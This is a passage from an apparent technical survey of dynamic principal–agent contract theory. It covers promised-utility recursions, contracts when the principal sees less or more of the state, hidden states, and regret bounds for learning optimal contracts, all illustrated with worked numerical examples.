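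In the basic model, the agent eventually retires on constant pay and stops working. This happens when $W$, the utility the principal has promised him, reaches either end of its range. At the low end, she has no utility left to take away from him. At the high end, he is so well paid that compensating him for effort costs too much. The one-shot example with square-root utility shows both effects. Effort costs the principal an extra $1.6W+0.73$. If L is worth 10 to her, effort is worthwhile only while $W$ is below about 4.5, and no contract can make him work if $W$ is below 0.1.

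The agent's alternatives change how the principal should motivate him. Better outside options make it harder to punish him later, so she relies more on immediate pay to motivate him and defers more of his wages to keep him from quitting. In the two-period example, half the gap in utility between a first L and a first R comes from immediate pay if he has to stay, but 95% does if he can leave. Sannikov finds the opposite effect on incentives when the principal can replace or promote the agent. In that case, wages vary less in the short run, the agent works harder, and the principal earns more.

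### Solving discrete-time models

Renner and Schmedders (2020) point out in *Discrete-time dynamic principal–agent models* that results from continuous time do not automatically apply in discrete time. They study an infinitely repeated task with finitely many outputs and continuous choices of effort and pay. If utilities and probabilities are continuous and choices lie within closed, bounded sets, the principal's problem has exactly one value function. Iterating from any guess, as in Phelan and Townsend's method, converges to this function because each round shrinks the error by at least a fixed proportion.

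The one-period problem for each promise is difficult because one constraint is itself an optimisation problem, requiring the recommended effort to be the agent's best choice among infinitely many. A common shortcut, the first-order approach, requires only that small changes in effort do not help the agent, so it can fail when a large change would help. Checking the answer afterwards does not always fix this, since the true optimum may not be among the candidates the shortcut produces.

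Renner and Schmedders instead write the requirement that no other effort level gives the agent higher expected utility as ordinary equations and inequalities, which is possible when his expected utility is a ratio of polynomials in his effort. A standard solver can then handle the whole problem. Other utility functions first need a polynomial approximation.

One application of the method is unemployment insurance, where the hidden action is a worker's effort to find a job. Benefits fall the longer he is out of work, and the incentive to search comes partly from the threat of a very large punishment in the distant future. If he can leave the scheme when it becomes worse than having no insurance, that threat is unavailable, and benefits may stay constant for a time.

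The method doesn't allow for hidden savings. A worker's response to a contract depends on his savings, so if they were hidden, the principal would need a separate promise and incentive constraint for every amount he might have saved. If savings could take any value in a continuous range, the principal would need infinitely many promises. Renner and Schmedders knew of no reliable method for solving such problems with continuous choices and an infinite horizon.

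### What carries over from the risk-neutral model

In a finite principal-agent MDP, the recursion in states and promises still works when the agent dislikes risk. If the agent cannot save, the principal can choose the utility he gets from each payment instead of the payment itself. For any given action, the incentive constraints are linear in these utilities, as they were in payments for a risk-neutral agent. The cost of providing these utilities is convex, so the principal solves a convex program instead of a linear one.

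The principal can no longer postpone payments without loss. In the two-period example, paying everything at the end would raise the average cost from 6.615 to 13.14, because the agent would have nothing to live on in the first period.

The principal may have to pay both the rent from limited liability and compensation for risk. If the agent's outside option in the one-shot example were worth zero, the principal would again pay 1 for L and nothing for R, at an average cost of 0.9. Of this, 0.64 is what visible effort would cost, 0.17 is the agent's rent and 0.09 compensates him for risk.

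Pay also still depends on the evidence about effort. Hopenhayn and Jarque study a worker whose single hidden action at the start has lasting effects on his output. The best contract ranks his pay by the likelihood ratio of his whole output history, whatever the period, and Rogerson's condition still holds. With square-root utility and independent outputs, higher pay goes with less variable pay. The repeated task has the opposite pattern. After a first L, the agent's second payment is higher on average and differs by 2.9 between L and R, compared with 1.9 after a first R.

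## When the principal sees less, or more, of the state

In the basic model, the principal sees every state the system passes through. A client who orders software may see only the finished product, or she may also hold a review halfway through. Zhang and Fang study what such a review is worth in a two-stage task. The agent first chooses one of $N_1$ initial actions, which leads to one of $S$ intermediate states. He then chooses one of $N_2$ final actions, which leads to an outcome. The principal values only the outcome and commits to her contract at the start.

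A standard contract pays only for outcomes. A pay-halfway contract also pays the agent for reaching certain intermediate states. A terminate-halfway contract pays for outcomes but ends the project if it reaches certain intermediate states, after which neither party gets anything.

### A review halfway through

In one of Zhang and Fang's examples, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. The student can first prepare for a mid-term presentation at a cost of 1.8, which gives him a 90% chance of passing. If he doesn't prepare, he fails. If he passes, the program is certain to work without further effort. If he fails, it works with probability 0.1, or 0.8 if he makes a further effort at a cost of 2.

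Suppose the teacher can pay only for a working program. Preparing raises the chance of one from 0.1 to 0.91, so she has to pay 1.8/0.81, or about 2.22. She keeps 2.53 on average and the student earns a rent of 0.22. If she can see the presentation, she can pay 2 for a pass and nothing for the program. The student then just covers his cost, and she keeps 2.75. This follows from the earlier rent formula, because a pass is impossible without preparing, whereas a working program has a likelihood ratio of only 9.1. (Zhang and Fang's own contract for this example adds 0.1 for a working program and earns her 2.66.)

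She could instead end the project after a fail and pay 2 for a working program. That also leaves the student no rent, but she loses the small chance that the program would work despite the fail, so she keeps 2.70.

The teacher earns 2.75 only if she can commit to her offers in advance. After a fail, she would like to offer the student 2.86 for a working program, which would raise her own remaining payoff from 0.5 to 1.71. But a student who expected this offer would mind failing less, so the teacher would have to pay 2.29 for a pass. Her total would then be 2.61, which is still more than she earns without seeing the presentation.

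### How much the intermediate state can add

An intermediate state can reveal which initial action the agent took, and it can reveal how promising the project now is. Zhang and Fang compare three cases, and the table gives the largest factor by which each contract can beat the best standard contract, up to a constant.

| What the intermediate state reveals | Pay halfway | Terminate halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
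| Nothing new, because each outcome can follow only one state | no gain | no gain |
| Only the project's prospects, because there is one initial action | no gain | $SN_2$ |
| The initial action, because each one leads to a known state | $N_1N_2$ | $N_1N_2$ |

In general, the factor is at most of order $SN_1N_2$. The proof considers a principal who gives the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of the reward. As the share rises, the agent switches from one plan to another at certain breakpoints. If he is indifferent at $\alpha$ between a plan with expected reward $R$ and cost $c$ and the next plan, with $R'$ and $c'$, then

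$$(R'-c')-(R-c)=(1-\alpha)(R'-R)\le(1-\alpha)R'.$$

The right-hand side is what the principal keeps if she offers that share. Each switch therefore adds no more to the joint payoff than she earns from the best share contract, so with $n$ breakpoints the joint payoff is at most $n$ times that amount. The agent's final actions change at most $SN_2$ times as the share rises, and between two such changes his initial action changes at most $N_1$ times.

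In the teacher's example, the review raises her profit by only 9%. The large factors come from problems built to produce them. One such problem has ten options, each of which adds 1 to the joint payoff of the one before but requires an extra effort a thousand times as costly as the previous one. A principal who offers a share of the reward keeps only about 1, whichever option she aims for, although the best option is worth 10. If that option has its own intermediate state, she can pay the agent's effort cost there and keep all 10.

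Zhang and Fang's constructions use this idea, but the costs as printed leave too large a gap before the cheapest option. The standard contract's earnings then grow with $N_2$, and the ratios grow only with $N_1$ or $S$. Different costs and rewards restore the stated factors.

### Paying differently for the same outcome

Neither of the new contracts lets the payment for an outcome depend on the intermediate state, as contracts in a principal-agent MDP can. Another of Zhang and Fang's examples shows why this matters. Success is free in state 1, costs the agent 1 in state 2, and is impossible in state 3. He can choose between two free initial actions:

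- A leads to state 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise to state 3.
- B leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

Suppose the principal wants the agent to choose B and always succeed. With a standard contract, she has to pay 10 for success, because a smaller payment would tempt him to choose A and avoid the effort. With a pay-halfway contract, she gets the same result for 1.45 on average. If she could pay 1 for success after state 2 and nothing for success after state 1, she would pay only 0.5 on average, which equals the agent's average cost of effort.

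Such state-dependent payments also do at least as well as ending the project, as long as no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal. In any state where she would have ended it, she can promise no payment and keep whatever the agent's free action produces.

Payments that depend on the state also make the contract easier to compute. Zhang and Fang show that the best standard contract is APX-hard to find, so, like the best Markovian policy, it is hard even to approximate closely. This is true even with a single initial action, where chance gives the agent one of $S$ sets of costs and abilities and one list of payments has to suit them all. Their exact algorithm solves a linear program for each of the $N_1N_2^S$ plans the agent could follow. With one initial action, three final actions and ten states, that is 59,049 programs. If payments can depend on the state, the same problem splits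 into ten separate one-shot problems, which take 30 linear programs in total.

### When only the agent knows the state

The recursion for a committed principal needed only one promise because the agent never knew more than she did about what could happen next. A private state changes this, as a two-period example shows. In the first period, the agent can train at a cost of 0.08, which makes him skilled. In the second, he chooses between left, at a cost of 0.8, and right, at no cost. Left gives L with probability 0.9 if he is skilled and 0.5 if he isn't. Right gives L with probability 0.1 in either case. As before, L is worth 14/9 to the principal.

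If the principal can see the agent's skill, she pays a skilled agent 1 for L and an unskilled one nothing. The skilled agent's rent of 0.1 more than covers the cost of training, so the agent trains and goes left, and the principal keeps 0.5.

Suppose the principal sees neither the agent's training nor his skill. If she checks that he can't gain by disobeying once, as she did with a public state, a payment of 1 still seems enough.

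| What the agent does | His payoff if L pays 1 | If L pays 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains and goes left | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Skips training and goes left | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Trains and goes right | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Skips training and goes right | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The agent gains nothing by only skipping training or only refusing to go left, but he gains by doing both. Once he has skipped training, he knows that going left is a poor choice for him, while the principal still believes he is skilled. She has to pay 1.1 to make him train and go left, which leaves her only 0.41.

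This can happen even if the agent doesn't see his own skill. If training worked only some of the time, he would still know whether he had trained, so his beliefs about his skill would differ from the principal's. Kwon (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard*, gives two conditions under which checking single deviations is still enough. One is that the agent sees the state, and the next state and the outcome depend only on the current state and action. This condition covers the training example if the principal's plan also specifies what an unskilled agent should do. If the plan is for him to go right, an agent who skips training and then follows the plan earns a tenth of the payment for L, and checking this one deviation gives the correct payment of 1.1.

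The other condition, for agents who may not see the state, requires that their possible beliefs can be ranked from pessimistic to optimistic and that the gain from a higher action rises with the state. If neither condition holds, the principal may have to check deviations that last several periods.

Asking the agent whether he is skilled would not help the principal in this example, because an agent who obeys is always skilled and she would learn nothing new. Kwon shows that the same is true whenever the hidden state depends only on the agent's action and not on the previous state.

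### A promise for each private state

*A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Phelan and Fernandes, 1999) extends the promised-utility method to private states that are linked over time. With these links, the agent's ranking of the contracts he might be offered next depends on a state that the principal can't see, so that ranking is no longer common knowledge. To handle this, the paper adds a "threat-keeping" constraint, which limits what an agent who has already deviated can get from the rest of the contract.

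In the training example, the principal carries two numbers into the second period. One is the promise $w$ to an agent who trained, and the other is the threat $\hat w$, the most that an agent who didn't train could earn. The agent trains if

$$w-0.08\ge\hat w.$$

A payment of 1 for L gives him 0.1 in both cases, so the condition fails. A payment of 1.1 gives a promise of 0.19 and a threat of 0.11, which is just enough to meet the condition.

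With more periods, she has to keep both numbers at every step, and with more private states she needs a number for each. Suppose she offers a contract $p(o)$ on a public outcome $o$, and let $z(o,x')$ be what the agent can expect afterwards if his true state is then $x'$. An agent in state $x$ can now get

$$w(x)=\max_a\left\{\sum_{o,x'}P_h(o,x'\mid x,a)\big[p(o)+z(o,x')\big]-c_h(x,a)\right\}.$$

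The principal must deliver the promised $w(x)$ exactly in states that an obedient agent can be in, but $w(x)$ need only be an upper limit on what he gets in states he could reach only by disobeying.

The number of combinations of promises grows exponentially with the number of private states. If each promise can take 100 values, the principal has to solve 100 problems per step with one private state, 10,000 with two and 10 billion with five. Some of these combinations are impossible to deliver, but she also has to work out which ones.

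According to Zhang and Zenios, Phelan and Fernandes apply the method to a planner who insures, at the lowest cost, a risk-averse agent whose income the planner cannot observe. If income tends to persist, an agent who hides a high income today can expect a higher income tomorrow than the planner believes, so he values the rest of the contract differently from an agent whose income really is low.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions* (Doepke and Townsend, 2004) adds hidden actions that influence the private state. In the basic version, the principal sees only the payments between her and the agent. She again needs a vector of promises, but she also faces many more constraints, because the agent can lie about his income and then disobey her recommendation. With five actions, he has $5^5=3{,}125$ ways of responding to her five possible recommendations.

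She can avoid listing them all by setting an upper limit on what a liar could get after each recommendation. She then checks each of the five actions against each of the five limits, and that the limits together are worth no more to him than honesty. That takes 26 constraints for each possible lie. In an earlier version of their paper, Doepke and Townsend instead have the agent report his income twice. They also find that the best contract can improve on ordinary saving and borrowing even if the agent can secretly store goods, for example when the return on storage is low.

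### Hidden state, visible action

A medical insurer may know which treatment a doctor gave without knowing how ill the patient was. Zhang and Zenios study this reverse case, in which only the agent sees the state but both parties see his action. The principal's reward must not reveal the state to her, because then the agent would have no private information. The agent can leave, but both parties are risk-neutral and payments can go in either direction, so his advantage comes entirely from his information.

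The principal could base pay on actions alone, but over several periods she can generally do better by asking the agent to report the state. Zhang and Zenios prove that she loses nothing by considering only contracts that prescribe an action and a payment for each report and make it optimal for him to report truthfully. In practice she can offer him a menu of these action-payment pairs, and his choice reveals the state.

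The principal summarizes the past with a vector $u$ that has one promise $u(x)$ for each possible state. In each period she must ensure that an agent in one state doesn't prefer the option meant for another. Given the vector, she can design the option for each state separately. Checking one lie at a time is enough, because an agent who lied yesterday is in some true state today, and the contract already gives him a reason to report it. A flat payment raises all the promises equally, so only the differences between them affect his honesty. With two states, she therefore has to track just one difference.

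One of their examples has two states, two periods and a 15% chance that the first state is 1. The most efficient plan uses action 1 throughout. The table shows the expected payoffs for each first state.

| | Joint payoff in states 1 and 2 | Agent's rent in states 1 and 2 | Principal's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient plan, state visible | 5.5 and 7.3 | 0 and 0 | 7.03 |
| Efficient plan, state hidden | 5.5 and 7.3 | 0 and 1.2 | 6.01 |
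| Best contract, state hidden | 4.5 and 7.3 | 0 and 0.8 | 6.20 |

The agent is tempted to report state 1 when the state is 2. To discourage him, the best contract makes the second period less efficient after a report of 1. It lowers the joint payoff in state 2 of that period from 5 to 3, but raises the agent's share there from 2 to 3. An honest agent, who really was in state 1, reaches that state with probability 0.5, so the extra 1 is worth 0.5 to him. It is worth only 0.1 to a liar, who reaches the state with probability 0.1. The principal can therefore cut the first payment by 0.5 without hurting the honest agent, while the liar loses 0.4, so the rent falls from 1.2 to 0.8. If the chance of state 1 were above 28.6%, she would lose more from the inefficiency than she would save in rent, and she would keep the efficient plan.

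The first action is the same in both states, so a contract based only on actions could not have separated the two states in the first period. The report matters only because of what it changes later, and that requires commitment.

Zhang and Zenios show that the principal's best value is a piecewise linear function of the promises. Their algorithm can therefore compute it exactly from a finite set of planes, without a grid. The number of planes can grow very quickly. Zhang and Zenios expect the method to be practical only for problems with few states and actions.

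### Private observations on both sides

In Gan and colleagues' *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, both the principal and the agent can have private information. In each step, they make their private observations, the agent sends the principal a report, the principal recommends an action to the agent, and then both act. Their actions determine each party's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The model has no separate payments, although one of the principal's actions could be to pay the agent.

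A nearly optimal plan can be computed in polynomial time if, at the end of each step, both parties learn the state and everything that happened. This condition is called hindsight observability. It is a strong condition for contract theory because the principal learns what the agent did, though too late to change her response within that step. The result therefore doesn't cover actions that stay hidden.

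For each state and pair of actions in the previous step, the algorithm finds the set of payoff pairs, one payoff for each party, that some plan can deliver. It approximates this convex set from inside with a polygon. To build the polygon, it cuts the set at evenly spaced values of the principal's payoff and keeps the points where each cut meets the edge, along with the points that give the agent the highest and lowest payoffs. Every payoff pair in the original set then has a counterpart in the polygon that gives the principal only slightly less and the agent the same amount, so the approximation never gives the agent a reason to disobey.

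A grid of promises lacks this advantage and also has to be much finer. To get within 0.1 of the best total over 10 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs 1,001 cuts per set. The guarantee for the grid in the hidden-action problem required 48 million promises. The cuts don't rely on the principal seeing the action, so the same idea should work for hidden actions with a public state, and she would not need to repair the plan by giving away a share of her reward.

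Without hindsight observability, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes NP. It remains PSPACE-hard when the agent sees the state but can only report it, and the principal acts without seeing it. If their interests are directly opposed, she can't gain from his reports, because he would send only reports that hurt her. She then has to solve a decision problem with a hidden state on her own, which is PSPACE-hard. The reverse case, in which she sees the state and only he acts, is also PSPACE-hard.

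That proof uses a setting where the principal and agent have opposed interests and there are no payments, so it doesn't show how hard Zhang and Zenios's problem is. Zhang and Zenios give an exact method for their problem, but they don't guarantee that it runs in polynomial time.

### What the principal needs to remember

The table compares what a principal who can commit has to remember in each case, and how hard her plan is to compute.

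| What the principal sees | What she carries forward | Computing her plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State and action | the current state | exact, in polynomial time |
| State only | the current state and one promise | as close to the best as she likes, in polynomial time |
| Action only | one promise for each possible state | exact, but practical only for small problems |
| Neither | one promise for each private state | practical only for small problems, even with limits on what a liar could get |
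| Private observations, with everything revealed after each step | the last state and actions, and one promise | as close to the best as she likes, in polynomial time |
| Private observations that stay private | in general, the whole history | PSPACE-hard |

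## Learning the agent's costs by varying the contract

All these methods assume that the principal knows the agent's costs and the transition probabilities. If she doesn't, she can learn more than an observer who has only old records, because she can change the payments and see how the agent responds.

### Finding the switching point

In the one-shot left-right example, if the principal pays nothing for R, the agent switches from right to left when the payment for L reaches

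$$x^*=\frac{\text{extra cost of left}}{\text{difference in the chance of L}}=\frac{0.8}{0.8}=1.$$

The switching point gives the principal only the ratio of the effort cost to the difference in probabilities. An agent whose effort costs 0.1 and raises the chance of L from 0.45 to 0.55 also switches at 1. The ratio is enough to set the payment in a one-step problem. Over several steps she also needs the cost, because it determines the agent's rent and so affects what he does in earlier steps. At a payment of 1, the original agent earns a rent of 0.1 and this one earns 0.45. To separate the cost from the difference in probabilities, she has to compare how often L occurs on either side of the switch.

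The principal can't see the agent switch, so she must infer it from the outcomes. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) use a test for a principal who knows the outcome probabilities but not the agent's cost. She offers the same contract several times, counts the outcomes that are more likely with effort, and compares their share with the midpoint between the shares expected with and without effort. In the left-right example, she concludes that the agent went left if more than half the outcomes are L. With nine trials, this conclusion is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

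She can then find the switching point by binary search. The payment should not exceed 14/9, the value of L, so she first tests 0.78. The agent goes right, so she tests 1.17. He goes left, so she tests 0.97, and so on. Eight tests, or 72 trials, place the switching point between 0.997 and 1.003, with less than a 1% chance of any mistake. For the agent who gets L with probability 0.55 or 0.45, an equally reliable test takes about 960 trials, and the whole search takes about 7,700.

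If she doesn't know the two probabilities of L either, she can first estimate them by paying nothing for a while and then paying the full 14/9. After the search, she should pay the upper end of the interval, because overpaying slightly costs her little but underpaying loses the agent's effort.

### The cost of learning

Experiments cost money because the principal offers contracts that she would not choose if she knew the agent. Her regret is the total she loses in this way. If $V^*$ is her expected payoff from the best contract and $V(p_t)$ her expected payoff from the one she offers in round $t$, her regret after $T$ rounds is

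$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V^*-V(p_t)\big].$$

Her regret from the 72-trial search is about 14, mostly from the three tests in which the agent goes right. If she pays 1.003 from then on, her regret after 1,000 trials is about 16, compared with 344 if she had never paid anything.

Theorists usually study how fast worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds $T$. Ignoring constants, regret of order $\sqrt T$ means a total loss of about 1,000 over a million rounds, and regret of order $T^{2/3}$ means a total loss of about 10,000. In both cases the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

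Poiani and colleagues prove that $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate for two actions and one fixed agent, up to logarithmic factors. The problem is hardest when the two actions have nearly the same effect. If their outcome probabilities differ by $\delta$, each test takes about $1/\delta^2$ rounds and the principal loses at most about $\delta$ per round, so she loses about $1/\delta$ over the whole search. When $\delta$ is below $1/\sqrt T$, she does better to pay nothing and accept the small loss. In both cases, her total loss is at most about $\sqrt T$.

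### Searching one step at a time

A farsighted agent's switching point also depends on his continuation values. In the two-step left-right example, if the principal pays 1 for L in both later states, the two later rents are equal and he switches at a first payment of 1. If she also raises the later payment after a first L to 1.2 while varying the first payment, his rent there rises from 0.1 to 0.28 and he switches at 0.82. If she ignored the change in rent, she would estimate his cost at 0.66 instead of 0.8.

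In Wu and colleagues' method, the principal therefore holds all later contracts fixed while she varies the contract at one step. The agent's continuation values then stay constant, so any change in his behaviour at that step comes from the payment she is varying. If she starts with the last step, she can work out the costs there, calculate the rents they imply, and allow for those rents when she studies the step before.

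She also needs the agent to visit the state she wants to study. To get nine visits to the state after a first R, she would need about 90 episodes if he went left at the start, but only 10 if she paid nothing there and let him go right. In general, Wu and colleagues have her pay him to reach the state. This payment doesn't affect his choice there, because he has already earned it. They assume he can reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

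### When the principal sees the action after paying

Wu and colleagues' learning results are for a principal who finds out what the agent did once she has paid him.

| Problem | What she knows at the start | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step, payment tied to the action | nothing about costs | $\sqrt T$ |
| One step, payment tied to the outcome | a contract that induces each action | $T^{2/3}$ |
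| One step, payment tied to the outcome | the agent's costs | $\sqrt T$ |
| Several steps, farsighted agent | the agent's costs | $\sqrt T$ |

The results for payments tied to outcomes also assume that she can induce every action by a clear margin, the inducibility condition described earlier.

The rate of $T^{2/3}$ comes from having to study the tempting alternatives, which the agent never takes under a good contract. Suppose she spends $N$ rounds inducing the various actions. This costs her up to about $N$, and leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt N$ in her estimates and so in her later contracts. Her total loss is roughly

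$$N+\frac{T}{\sqrt N},$$

which is smallest when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

If the principal knows the agent's costs, she can learn about the outcome probabilities of alternative actions from the payments at which the agent switches between them. Wu and colleagues give an example where an action costing 1/2 always succeeds and a free action fails with an unknown probability $\mu$. The agent switches when the payment for success is $1/(2\mu)$, so finding the switching point reveals $\mu$. Her precision doubles each time she halves the interval containing the switching point, whereas doubling the precision of an observed frequency takes four times as many trials. With more outcomes, she has to find a boundary between regions of contracts instead of a single point, but she can still use the known costs to work out the differences in probability. The method needs the costs of different actions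 to be clearly different, because if two costs were equal, the boundary would fit probability differences of any size. It also needs each action to be the agent's best response over a large enough region of contracts for random sampling to find it.

Wu and colleagues give two regret bounds for problems with several steps. The first requires inducibility only for whole trajectories, but they have no fast way to compute the contracts. The second uses their fast backward recursion, but it contains the factor $\lambda^{-(H-1)}$, where $\lambda$ is the inducibility margin at each step. Over ten steps, this factor is about 7.5 for a margin of 0.8 and about 51,000 for a margin of 0.3.

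Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best plan a principal could announce at the start, but the fast version relies on the recursion, which finds only the best plan without commitment. In the two-step left-right example, a principal who learned the recursion's plan perfectly would still earn 0.056 less than that benchmark in every episode, so her regret would grow in proportion to $T$. The fast version's guarantee can therefore hold only if regret is measured against the best plan without commitment.

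A principal who never sees the agent's action would have to repeat each contract until she could infer the action. Wu and colleagues estimate that this could multiply the number of episodes by a further factor of $H$, but they do not prove a bound. The actual increase must also depend on how similar the actions are. The search above needed nine trials per test for one agent and 960 for the other, whereas a principal who saw the action would need only one. The inference also relies on transition probabilities that she may still be trying to learn.

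### When the principal sees only outcomes

If the principal never sees the action, she could try many contracts and keep the one that earns her the most. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard problem in learning theory, with each contract as an arm. There are infinitely many contracts, so she has to choose a finite set to try. Her payoff jumps wherever the agent changes his action, so she can't rely on similar contracts giving similar results, as she usually could in such problems.

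Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014), in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, study a principal who hires a new, randomly chosen worker in each round. They assume that more effort makes better outcomes more likely, and they consider only contracts that never pay less for a better outcome. Increasing the extra pay for better outcomes raises both the value of the work and the average payment. The principal can therefore bound the profit of every contract in a region by trying only the region's lowest and highest contracts.

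Suppose a region contains the contracts that pay between 0.9 and 1.1 for L. At 0.9 the agent goes right, which is worth 0.16 to the principal and costs her 0.09. At 1.1 he goes left, which is worth 1.4 and costs her 0.99. With a contract in between, she can't earn more than 1.4 − 0.09 = 1.31 or less than 0.16 − 0.99 = −0.83. This range is wide, so the algorithm divides the region once it has enough data. Between 1 and 1.1 the agent always goes left, and the range is only 0.41 to 0.5.

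The regret of Ho and colleagues' algorithm is of order $T^{(1+d)/(2+d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The "width dimension" $d$ measures how quickly the number of promising but uncertain regions grows as the principal examines the contracts at a finer scale. The rate is $\sqrt T$ if $d=0$ and $T^{3/4}$ if $d=2$. This regret is measured only against the best contract in a chosen set of candidates. If the principal could pay only multiples of 0.3 for L, the best candidate would pay 1.2 and earn her 0.32, and regret would not include the 0.18 she loses by excluding a payment of 1.

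### Why more outcomes slow learning

*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removed the restrictions on actions and contracts, except that payments must lie between 0 and 1. Its algorithm's regret is of order $T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of outcomes. With many outcomes, this is almost proportional to $T$. For any contract, small changes in some directions do little harm, but these directions differ between contracts, so the algorithm has to search the whole space of contracts finely. A linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the reward, is easier to learn because setting the share slightly too high always does little harm. Regret against the best linear contract grows as $T^{2/3}$.

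Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found the exact rate for general contracts, $T^{m/(m+1)}$ up to logarithmic factors. They avoid the jumps in profit by adding each payment to the probability of its outcome and searching over these sums. In the left-right example, the sum is the payment for L plus the chance of L. As the payment passes 1, the chance of L jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, so the sum jumps from 1.1 to 1.9. The principal can reach the values in between by moving the payment back and forth around 1.

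| Target for the sum | Payment for L | Average chance of L | Principal's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | about 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1.8 | about 1 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The principal's payoff no longer jumps, so a target close to the best one earns nearly as much. She can reach a target without knowing the chance of L. After each round, she takes the payment and adds 1 if the outcome was L. She then raises the payment slightly if this sum is below the target and lowers it slightly if the sum is above.

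With $m$ outcomes, the principal needs to search only $m-1$ payment differences, because adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change the agent's incentives. A grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ therefore has about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ points. She loses about $T\varepsilon$ because the best point may lie between grid points, and about $\sqrt{T\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}}$ while finding the best grid point. These losses balance when $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(m+1)}$, which gives a total loss of about $T^{m/(m+1)}$.

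No method can improve on this rate in general. Ai and colleagues construct problems in which lowering the cost of one action creates a slightly better contract but changes the agent's behaviour only in a small region of contracts. The principal therefore has to search about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ regions, and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds in each to detect a difference of size $\varepsilon$.

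Zhu and colleagues stated a lower bound on regret of order $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$. If $m$ counts every outcome, this contradicts the new result, because with two outcomes the bound would be of order $T^{3/4}$, while Ai and colleagues achieve $T^{2/3}$. Ai and colleagues say that the earlier proof uses more outcomes than the theorem counts, and that it treats losses on different outcomes separately although they add up.

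### Easier cases

The hard problems in these lower bounds have a huge number of actions. In *Learning Optimal Contracts*, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) consider a fixed agent with only $n$ actions and obtain regret of order $m^nT^{4/5}$. The contracts divide into at most $n$ regions, one for each action, with flat boundaries, so the principal can search for the boundaries instead of trying contracts everywhere. She repeats each contract to estimate its outcome frequencies, and treats actions with similar frequencies as one. If she discovers a new action, or finds that two groups of actions belong together, she starts mapping the regions again.

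The factor $m^n$ weakens this guarantee. With ten outcomes and two actions, the bound falls below $T$ only after ten billion rounds, even ignoring constants. The principal also must cap payments, because the best contract may pay for a rare outcome an amount so large that she would otherwise never think to test it.

Poiani and colleagues' bounds for two actions do not depend on the number of outcomes. The principal knows the outcome probabilities, so she can calculate the cheapest contract for any strength of incentive and has to learn only the strength. If a different agent arrives in each round, and the agents' costs may follow any pattern, the best possible regret rate is $T^{2/3}$. Poiani and colleagues report that, for linear contracts, *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) improves the rate to $\sqrt T$ when there are few actions and few types of agent.

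The table compares these rates for ten outcomes. The last column shows the factor by which the number of rounds must increase to halve the principal's average regret, if regret grows exactly at the stated rate.

| Result | Main restriction | Growth of regret | Rounds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poiani and colleagues, fixed agent | two actions, known probabilities | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 |
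| Poiani and colleagues, changing agents | two actions, known probabilities | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, linear contracts | benchmark is the best linear contract | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | fixed agent, few actions | $T^{4/5}$ | 32 |
| Ai and colleagues | bounded payments | $T^{10/11}$ | 2,048 |
| Zhu and colleagues, general contracts | bounded payments | $T^{20/21}$ | about 2.1 million |

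These are all one-step results. A principal could apply them to an MDP by treating each complete sequence of states as one outcome, but two states over ten steps already give 1,024 sequences. Under Ai and colleagues' rate, she would need $2^{1025}$ times as many episodes to halve her average regret. A useful method would have to learn each step separately, as Wu and colleagues do, but without seeing the actions. There appears to be no regret bound for such a method yet.

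*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies MDPs in which the principal pays for actions directly, so effort isn't hidden, but the agent may be learning too. The principal keeps each offer fixed for a batch of episodes, long enough that the agent's early mistakes matter little, and then checks how often he chose the action she was paying for. The guarantee covers their joint payoff and does not show that the principal herself does well.

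### What one pay experiment can show

A firm with an existing pay scheme may only want to know how to improve it. It could run an A/B test, paying some workers under the current contract and others under a slightly different one. Georgiadis and Powell's *A/B Contracts* (2022) gives conditions under which one such test is enough to find the best small change, provided the firm knows how workers value money.

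The reasoning is simplest for a risk-neutral worker who chooses a single level of effort that varies smoothly. A little more effort then shifts the outcome probabilities in the same direction whatever caused it, and different contracts change only the size of the shift. Suppose the test changes the payments by $d(o)$ and the probabilities shift by $g(o)$. A different small change $t(o)$ should then shift them by

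$$g(o)\times\frac{\sum_{o'}t(o')\,g(o')}{\sum_{o'}d(o')\,g(o')}.$$

The sums measure how much extra pay a little more effort would bring under each change. The firm never needs to learn the cost of effort. Here is an example:

| | Bad | Fair | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the firm | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Current payment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Current probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Shift when the test pays 0.2 more for "good" | −3 points | +1 point | +2 points |

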